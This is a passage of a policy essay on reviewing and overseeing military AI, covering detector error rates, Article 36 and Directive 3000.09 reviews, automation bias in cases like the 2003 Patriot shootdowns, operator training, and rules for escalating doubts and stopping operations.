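The first and last rows of the table show the same detector with the same error rates. Only the place differs, but the share of flags that are correct falls from 32 to nine per cent. A test result from one district can therefore mislead a commander in the next, even if the detector's error rates are the same there.

A detector often performs worse in conditions that differ from those in which it was tested. It learns whatever features separated military from civilian objects in its training images, and these may have little to do with the vehicles. If most of the armoured vehicles stood in sand with tracks behind them, the software may have learned to look for tracks, and it could then flag a tractor that leaves tracks in snow. Rain changes how warm a vehicle looks to a thermal camera, dust blurs outlines, and a low sun adds long shadows. If bad weather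 triples the rate of false flags to six per cent, the original detector raises 594 false flags and only 14 per cent of all its flags are right. Testing more images from the same summer would not have revealed this, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the detector's performance that summer.

Deception is worse because an opponent chooses the difficult cases. If the enemy sets out 300 decoys and the detector flags nine in ten of them, that adds 270 false flags, and the share of flags that are correct drops to 17 per cent. The enemy can also watch which vehicles are attacked and use that to disguise the rest. Testers can hire a team to try to fool the software, but a real enemy may have more time and better ideas.

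### Legal review of new weapons

The oldest instrument for such a review is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol binds Britain and Australia. The United States has not ratified it but reviews its weapons under Defense Department rules.

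The lawyer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. The answers for a rifle depend mostly on its physical properties, but the lawyer can't determine whether a force can direct a weapon that uses AI at a specific military objective without error rates from realistic tests. If the detector's flags triggered a weapon, and two in three were wrong, it would be hard to argue that the force was directing it at military objectives. The same flags would raise few legal objections if an analyst only used them to decide where to look.

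Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate, creates no international body to check the reviews, and does not require states to publish them. Lawyers also disagree about how far "means or method of warfare" covers software that only makes recommendations. A state that reads the phrase narrowly may never submit the detector for legal review, even though the detector could influence hundreds of strikes.

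### The two senior reviews in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires political and military approval, as well as legal review, for certain autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the system before formal development. Before fielding, the system needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

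At the development stage, the officials mostly check the design and plans. The design has to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it has to stop or get further input from the operator. There must also be a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

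Before the officials approve fielding, tests must have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly when it goes wrong. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching functions off, and monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data and how the system is used. If the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from what the officials approved, the system must go through both reviews again. This rule addresses the problem of test results that do not carry over to new conditions, but someone still has to judge whether a change, such as moving from sand to snow, is substantial.

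According to Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, quoted in Breaking Defense, a working group gathers the information and puts "the paper package together", and the senior officials make the decision. The Department of Defense set no maximum error rate. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so the officials have to decide case by case what is acceptable.

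In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews. A provision in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days. The department tells the public much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had been reviewed, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still largely unforthcoming. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever refused a weapon, or how often.

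### What falls outside the directive

The senior reviews do not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. They also do not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles, ships or drones against attack, if those weapons select only equipment, not people, as targets. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are exempt too. All of these weapons still need testing and a legal review.

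The exemption for defensive weapons is reasonable, since a ship's crew cannot consult anybody while a missile approaches. But whether a weapon qualifies depends on its intended target, while the danger comes from what it may mistake for that target. An air-defence gun meant to shoot at drones qualifies, although the main hazard may be that it fires at a crewed helicopter returning to base.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. It would therefore not apply to the vehicle detector, a language model that summarises intelligence or a program that ranks targets for a commander, unless the software were part of a weapon. The directive's central term, "unintended engagement", also fits decision support badly, because it is defined as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.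 If an officer deliberately strikes a pickup truck because software has mislabelled it, the officer did intend to hit that truck, so on a literal reading the strike would not be an unintended engagement.

The directive requires developmental and operational tests of AI in weapons, though it does not set detailed protocols. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore overstates somewhat when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The directive does leave out most of the AI that staff use before a weapon is involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the software that links sensors, analysis and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's proposal to cover AI that materially influences decisions on force would have a similar effect.

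A broader definition would also cover a huge number of programs, including map layers and translation tools, and three senior officials can't review them all. It seems better to sort decision-support software by how directly its output leads to the use of force, and to reserve senior review for programs that nominate targets or estimate civilian harm.

International discussions have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely mix up semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous systems. These distinctions may soon matter more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where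 AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

For a while, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* covered part of what Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. The framework banned a few uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, it required a risk assessment, realistic testing, independent review, training and monitoring. These requirements depended on the possible consequences of a use, so they could apply to decision-support software as well as to weapons.

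The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the phrase almost certainly covers it because the framework was issued under Memorandum 25.

The new memorandum still requires testing and says that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard test methods. The policy should be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing and an impact assessment for high-impact AI, so much of the old procedure could return. However, the common list of bans and minimum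 practices was dropped immediately, before officials had written a replacement.

Readers of the memorandum mostly agree on its direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that it shifts priority from governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, describes its treatment of civil liberties as "lip service". The text alone does not support EPIC's verdict, because much depends on the policies that officials write under the memorandum.

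The White House also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). By late November no amended directive appeared to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to the procedure. Annual reviews could help the directive keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a yearly opportunity to remove a test that has delayed a popular weapon.

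### The British and Australian methods

Britain's approach covers decision support from the start. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in 2024, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains how the ministry applies it. Each of 17 organisations, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures it has processes for applying the ministry's five ethical principles and passing serious risks upwards. The officer submits an annual statement with evidence that an auditor can check. The requirements vary with the risk, so a tool for scheduling repairs needs less scrutiny than a targeting aid.

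The ministry calls these officers' role "strategic and facilitative", and they do not develop, test or certify systems. They can find that the Army has no proper way to review a detector, but the people who run the project and those above them make the decision about a particular detector. This keeps responsibility with people who know the system, but their careers often depend on delivering it.

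Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) is a set of questions and tools for project managers. It came out of a workshop and does not represent the government's views. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes its five "facets": who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. These divide into 20 topics, such as human factors, supply chain, protected symbols and surrender.

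A project team starts with a checklist. To complete it, the team describes the military context and the decisions that the AI supports, explains how the AI works with operators and how the team will prevent misuse, names the frameworks it will follow, consults experts, and chooses suitable tests. The team then enters its concerns in a risk matrix. Each row links an activity to an ethical topic and records the risk, the action, the person responsible, the deadline and the status. For the detector, one row could list buses with roof luggage as a high risk and assign the chief engineer to collect 2,000 images and retest by 1 March, with the status "not started". A project with higher risks also needs a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, in which the contractor sets out how it will meet legal and ethical requirements.

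Gaetjens and colleagues were the first to apply the method formally, analysing an imagined command system in which one operator directs many uncrewed vehicles. They based the system on Allied IMPACT, a research system with which a single operator managed 17 vehicles in a 2018 exercise. Since one such vehicle usually needs a team of about four, a single operator could replace 68 people or more. They found gaps in policy on accountability, training and data. They also suggested that the fastest or most accurate algorithm is not always the best, because a commander may judge better with a less efficient algorithm whose reasoning resembles human decision-making.

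The study shows that the questions can turn up real design problems, but not that the method prevents harm, because the system was imagined and had not been fielded. The study was also small, with one full-time worker for three months and interviews with six experts, two of whom were co-authors. The team used parts of the checklist but not the risk matrix.

Athena AI is an Australian targeting aid that helps operators recognise people and objects that the law of war protects, such as hospitals. Roberson and colleagues described its development in a short 2022 article, *A method for ethical AI in defence: A case study on developing trustworthy autonomous systems*. Lawyers and ethicists worked with the engineers while they were building it, when the design was still easy to change. Marking hospitals also prompts operators to consider the law when they are choosing a target. But an operator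 may take the absence of a mark as proof that a building is not a hospital. The article is a reflection by people who worked on the project, so it is weak evidence that the approach reduces errors.

### Whether the reviews happen

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its guidelines for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, the GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of more than 300 projects that use AI. The ten included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The GAO compared the projects with a 2021 memorandum's six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

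Most of the teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, and six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent. The officials also reported on their own projects, some of which were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have planned its monitoring yet. The tenets are guidance, so departing from them breaks no rule. Still, the survey shows that review is incomplete in at least some projects, and officials have little reason to exaggerate such gaps to an auditor.

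The GAO's findings on staff are firmer because they do not depend on a sample. The division that teaches the department about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the other posts. Officials told the GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them do better. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage and to define its oversight body's responsibilities more clearly. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

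In a self-assessment, the UK Ministry of Defence set out to measure how mature its organisations' practices were. It describes its implementation as being at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and governance. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. These findings are useful, but an organisation can have a senior officer, a training course and an annual statement without ever having changed a design.

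### Checklists and the power to refuse

Officials who fill in enough forms learn which answers get a project through. A team can write "an analyst checks every flag" in the box for human oversight without working out that the checks take ten hours a day. The GAO's phrase "at least initial steps" would apply to such a team. If reviewers read only the forms and never see the software, the review may do harm, because a commander will trust a system more once it is approved.

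Checklists can be useful. Someone who has to fill in a detector's number of false flags per correct one will probably notice if the detector has a problem. But a bad answer has to lead to action, so reviewers need the power to refuse approval.

On paper, Directive 3000.09 lets officials stop a weapon by withholding approval. But this power covers a narrow class of weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, and the same officials also want new weapons in service. Britain's senior officers and the Pentagon's responsible AI staff can look at a wider range of systems but have much less authority.

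Hegseth has moved to speed up reviews of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version on 10 November, so some of these details may have changed.

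There is a good argument for this. Drones can kill soldiers while a review is under way, so the review should count the risks of not having a system as well as the risks of using it. Requiring reasons for a refusal is also fair, as long as approvals require them too. The ban on repeated reviews worries me more. A jammer or gun that passed its tests in a desert may behave differently beside an airport, but a reviewer may look at it again only if someone accepts the new location as a material change.

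To use a veto well, reviewers need test data from people who do not answer to the project manager, and enough technical knowledge to see what the tests left out. They will also hesitate to stop a whole programme over one defect, so it helps if they can refuse part of a request. For example, they could approve the detector for six months, in open country but not in towns, and only for units with enough analysts to compare every flag with the original image. This check protects people only if the analysts are able and willing to disagree with the software.

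## Training operators to check what the system tells them

People often miss a system's mistakes, yet reviewers rely on them to catch these when they approve a system on condition that a person checks its output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in hospitals, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

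### Acting on a wrong output, and missing what has no flag

An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output. For example, an analyst passes on a flag that marks a bus as a military vehicle, although the image shows a row of windows. An operator makes an error of omission by missing something the system did not flag. The same analyst might skip every unflagged image and never see the children playing beside a building on the target list. Errors of omission are harder to study and correct because they usually involve no decision by the analyst.

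Better systems can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, since an analyst who has checked 500 correct flags in a row has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. People also defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Intelligence assessments are often very hard to verify.

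Operators can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training that only made operators more suspicious would therefore make some incidents more likely.

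### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot's software applied fixed rules instead of learning from data, but it classified targets for a crew that had little time to check them. Investigators published unusually detailed findings about why the crew believed its classifications.

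On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

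The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a failed power supply. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft around them.

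The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board considered this crew fully trained, yet their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the threats specific to Iraq or on how to identify a false alarm.

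The second loss resulted from a precaution taken after the first. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, commanders kept launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that they could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor, finding no ballistic missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley says that the tactical director either did not know what his order would do or forgot in the rush.

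The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defence, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriots destroyed the aircraft on two of these sorties, or about one in 20,000. Because the batteries engaged only 11 targets, 18 per cent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. As with the vehicle detector, harmless objects greatly outnumbered real targets. Crews can learn this ratio before a shift without engineering training.

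In 1992, after anecdotal reports of close calls in the first Gulf War, Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automated air defence. He argued for caution with the automatic mode, without success. A senior member of the Army's investigating team told him years later that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley also says that before 2003, units considered a crew ready to join the rotation if it could carry out "rote drills", whether or not its members could tell when the system was wrong.

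Afterwards, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from the script. This is one insider's account, without numbers, but it suggests that crews had become better at recognising the old accidents than at doubting the system in a new situation.

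### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults for automation bias, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

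In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's AI background, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, people with the lowest score had a 20 per cent probability of switching. The probability peaked at 25 per cent for people with a middling score and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. They explain this by arguing that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

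The curve measures switching, though, which is not always a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. People with a strong AI background may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. A more useful result is that, among participants who had done badly in practice, the share who used the algorithm's advice correctly rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

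Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These shares understate the problem because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, based on a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, AI background, age and sex.

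The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when the instructions described it as still in testing. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference. An armed force would want its operators to respond as the cadets did, and West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training caused the difference, because the cadets had volunteered for the survey and took it three years after the civilians, when more people had used AI.

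Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the civilians (45.1 per cent). The cadets' figure looks doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis has 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of these rounds, including those in which a cadet was right from the start and had no reason to switch.

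Neither experiment tested errors of omission. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so participants faced a different situation from an operator whose system fails once a month.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with radiologists that comes closer to that position. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

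Language models add another difficulty because they can give reasons and cite sources for wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 answers that physicians gave both with and without a model's help. When physicians were right unaided and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer 65 per cent of the time. They kept it 92 per cent of the time when they thought that none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but 35 per cent when they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because the model's answer had already persuaded them. Still, a commander who requires an AI intelligence summary to cite its reports should not assume that the citations will make it easier for analysts to reject a wrong summary.

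These experiments tested doctors and cadets, not targeting officers, and none measured whether training prevents harm in war. They do show that well-educated people with relevant skills often follow wrong advice, and that the rate varies a lot between groups and conditions, so training may be able to reduce it.

### Why a third reviewer may add little

A common remedy is to have more people check. If three reviewers each missed ten per cent of errors, and missed them independently of one another, all three would miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one error in 1,000.

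Now suppose that five per cent of the errors are in a record that all three reviewers trust and cannot test, such as a database entry for a building. The reviewers miss all of these errors but still catch 99.9 per cent of the others. About 5.1 per cent of all errors then get through (5% + 95% × 0.1%), or 51 in 1,000 instead of one.

If *c* is the share of errors that are in the common record, *m* is the share of other errors that each reviewer misses, and *n* is the number of reviewers, then the share of all errors that survives review is *c* + (1 − *c*)*mⁿ*. Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term.

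| Reviewers | Errors that survive, all independent | Errors that survive, 5% in a common record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

A second reviewer is worth adding in both columns, but after the third, extra staff make almost no difference in the right-hand column. If one of the three reviewers instead gets recent photographs and uses them to catch 90 per cent of the errors in the record, the share that survives falls from 5.1 to about 0.6 per cent without any new staff. Press accounts of the Minab strike suggest that several people can review a target in good faith and still rely on the same outdated entry.

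Reviewers can also influence one another. A lawyer who sees that two analysts have approved a target may check it less carefully. Machines can have the same effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz games in which teams consulted two AI assistants, and found that when one assistant confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. A second language model that reads the same intelligence reports as the first could make a shared error more convincing. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that AI assistance helps less when its evidence overlaps with what the person already has, and proposes training the AI to supply what the person lacks.

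An army should establish what information each reviewer has that the others lack. It helps if reviewers write down their judgement before they learn what the others decided. If nobody in the chain can test a record, the commander can infer very little about it from the number of signatures on the approval form.

### What operators should learn and practise

Operators first need to know how their particular system fails where they use it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) lists programming errors, electronic warfare, bad training data and deliberately poisoned data as causes of failure. A course has to turn these into specific problems that operators can recognise. For example, it would have been useful for a Patriot crew in 2003 to learn that a descending friendly jet whose IFF had failed could look like an anti-radiation missile. Operators of the vehicle detector would need to learn that luggage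 on a bus roof causes false alarms. The unit that operates the system should receive the test results from the design review so that its training can draw on them.

General warnings seem much less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial which found that telling people "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't work. People already know this, and the warning doesn't help them decide whether the answer on the screen is wrong.

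Operators also need practice in catching errors, and a good system rarely gives them any. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and an analyst checks 50 a day, the analyst meets an error about once a month and may never learn that it was one. Instructors can plant errors in an exercise and tell analysts afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. Hawley wanted crews to train on "tough cases" for the same reason.

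The planted errors should vary, or operators will learn to spot only the kinds that caused past accidents. Some should be omissions, such as a hospital that the software has left unmarked. The exercise should also include surprising outputs that are correct, and instructors should score how many of these operators accept, because otherwise an operator could pass by rejecting everything.

A single exercise is a poor measure of one person's skill, however. An analyst who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. Instructors learn more by watching how people work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible falsehoods in a language model's answers and recorded what users did next. Users who adopted few of the falsehoods read the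 task carefully and navigated the material in detail, while those who adopted many skipped the initial reading and pasted whole paragraphs from the model. An instructor can notice and correct the second group's habits in an afternoon.

Operators are worth training to make their own judgment before they see the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that this reduces over-reliance. An analyst who has already written "bus" has to explain a change to "military vehicle". Judging first takes time because the analyst does the work that the software was supposed to save. A unit with too few analysts could require it only for a random sample of images and for every output that may lead directly to a strike.

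Analysts should also learn to check the system's output against an independent source. This is harder than it sounds, because two reports that draw on the same old database count as one source. Analysts should ask where the information originally came from, how old it is, and whether anyone has looked at the place since. For example, a drone photograph taken this morning is an independent check on a building's ten-year-old database entry, but an AI summary of that entry is not.

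Finally, operators need refreshers when the software or the procedure changes. An update may fix the failures a crew knows about and introduce others, leaving the crew suspicious of the wrong outputs. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* cites earlier evidence that even a more capable AI can hurt the performance of the team that uses it. A ten-minute drill on the new launcher procedure might have saved the F/A-18's pilot. Commanders had changed the procedure before the aircraft was lost, and a tactical director apparently did not have in mind what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

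Current requirements are more general. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train users well enough to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, but doesn't specify how. General courses, such as the basic AI course that the US Marine Corps now requires, can give people a common vocabulary by explaining what a model is, why it produces false information and what automation bias means. But a single course for clerks, mechanics and targeting officers can't teach each of them how their own system fails, and attending it doesn't show that they can catch an error.

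A short course that takes people from almost no knowledge of AI to a little may also move them towards the point on Horowitz and Kahn's curve where people switch most readily. The survey did not follow anyone through a course, so this may not happen. Armed forces could easily test this by giving recruits the same exercise with planted errors before and after the course.

### When an operator has only seconds

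Training may not help a person who has to decide in a few seconds, because checking a source takes longer than that and people under pressure fall back on what they have drilled. Hawley broadly agrees. He argues that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening correctly at once. The Army general who asked for his help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that better training will only partly solve this problem.

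This is a strong argument against relying on training alone, but drilled behaviour also comes from training. The Patriot crew fired early partly because the Army had taught them to. It could have taught them that Iraq's known weapons made some threats less likely than others, and given them a rule based on this, such as holding fire on a lone anti-radiation missile track for as long as the battery can still defend itself. A crew can follow such a rule within a minute because they don't have to work out the reasoning themselves. However, waiting may kill the crew if the track is a real missile, so commanders need to base the rule on the enemy's actual weapons and review it when these change.

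When even a simple rule takes too long to apply, the design has to provide the remedy. The Royal Air Force's board thought the Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter. The head of its Strike Command recommended that aircraft confirm their IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. These changes protect an aircraft without the missile crew having to make a decision. The Defense Science Board wanted new software and displays, as well as new training, to give operators more control.

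Most uses of decision support leave more time for checking. Analysts and lawyers may work on a planned target for hours or days, and the technology does not require them to approve it in seconds. If they have only seconds because a commander wants more targets per day, the commander can give them more time.

### Training and blame

The other objection is that training shifts blame from designers to operators. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Training could make it easier to blame the operator, because an investigator can point to a certificate and say that the operator should have known better.

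After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker and ten sailors died. According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), the US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

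But the operator does not always get the blame. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to the aircraft's faulty IFF and said the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. This spared the crew but also diverted attention from the Patriot's criteria and training. The British board, whose service had lost two men, criticised both, along with British instructions to aircrew.

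Operators should keep some responsibility for what they approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of research on AI risks, notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. A person who never has to explain an approval has less reason to look closely. It is fair to hold an analyst responsible for ignoring a photograph on the screen, but not if the software never displayed the photograph or the analyst had four seconds and 200 targets. To tell these cases apart, a unit has to record how much time the operator had and which sources were available.

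Training results can also reveal problems with the system's design. If trained analysts miss three in ten planted errors under realistic time pressure, design reviewers can no longer treat "an analyst checks every flag" as a reliable safeguard. If the analysts still miss three in ten after further practice, the fault lies with the system or the workload, and the army should change the display, reduce the number of flags or restrict the system's use.

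## Raising a doubt and stopping an operation

An analyst who spots an error prevents harm only if someone then holds back the operation. Analysts usually can't do this alone, because a commander has ordered the operation and other units are already preparing for it. Armed forces can therefore establish procedures for concern escalation and stop authority in advance. Concern escalation means passing a doubt about a system or its output to someone with the authority to act on it. Stop authority is a recognised right to halt an operation or system without first getting a superior's consent.

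### What a rule for raising a doubt has to settle

A rule for escalating concerns needs to define what triggers a report. An instruction to "report any concerns" leaves a tired lieutenant to decide whether a hunch counts. It helps to list observable triggers, such as two sources that disagree, a claim whose original evidence nobody can find, or software running outside the conditions reviewers approved. People should still be free to report other doubts.

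The doubt has to reach someone who can hold the operation and who did not produce the work in question. The rule should identify this person by post and provide for a deputy, because doubts can also arise at night. The deadline for an answer depends on the last moment the operation can be called off. For example, if a boarding team leaves in 40 minutes, a one-hour deadline is too long.

The most important factor is probably whether the operation waits while a superior considers the doubt. If it goes ahead unless the superior objects, a busy superior can dismiss the doubt by not answering. Requiring an answer before the operation proceeds prevents this.

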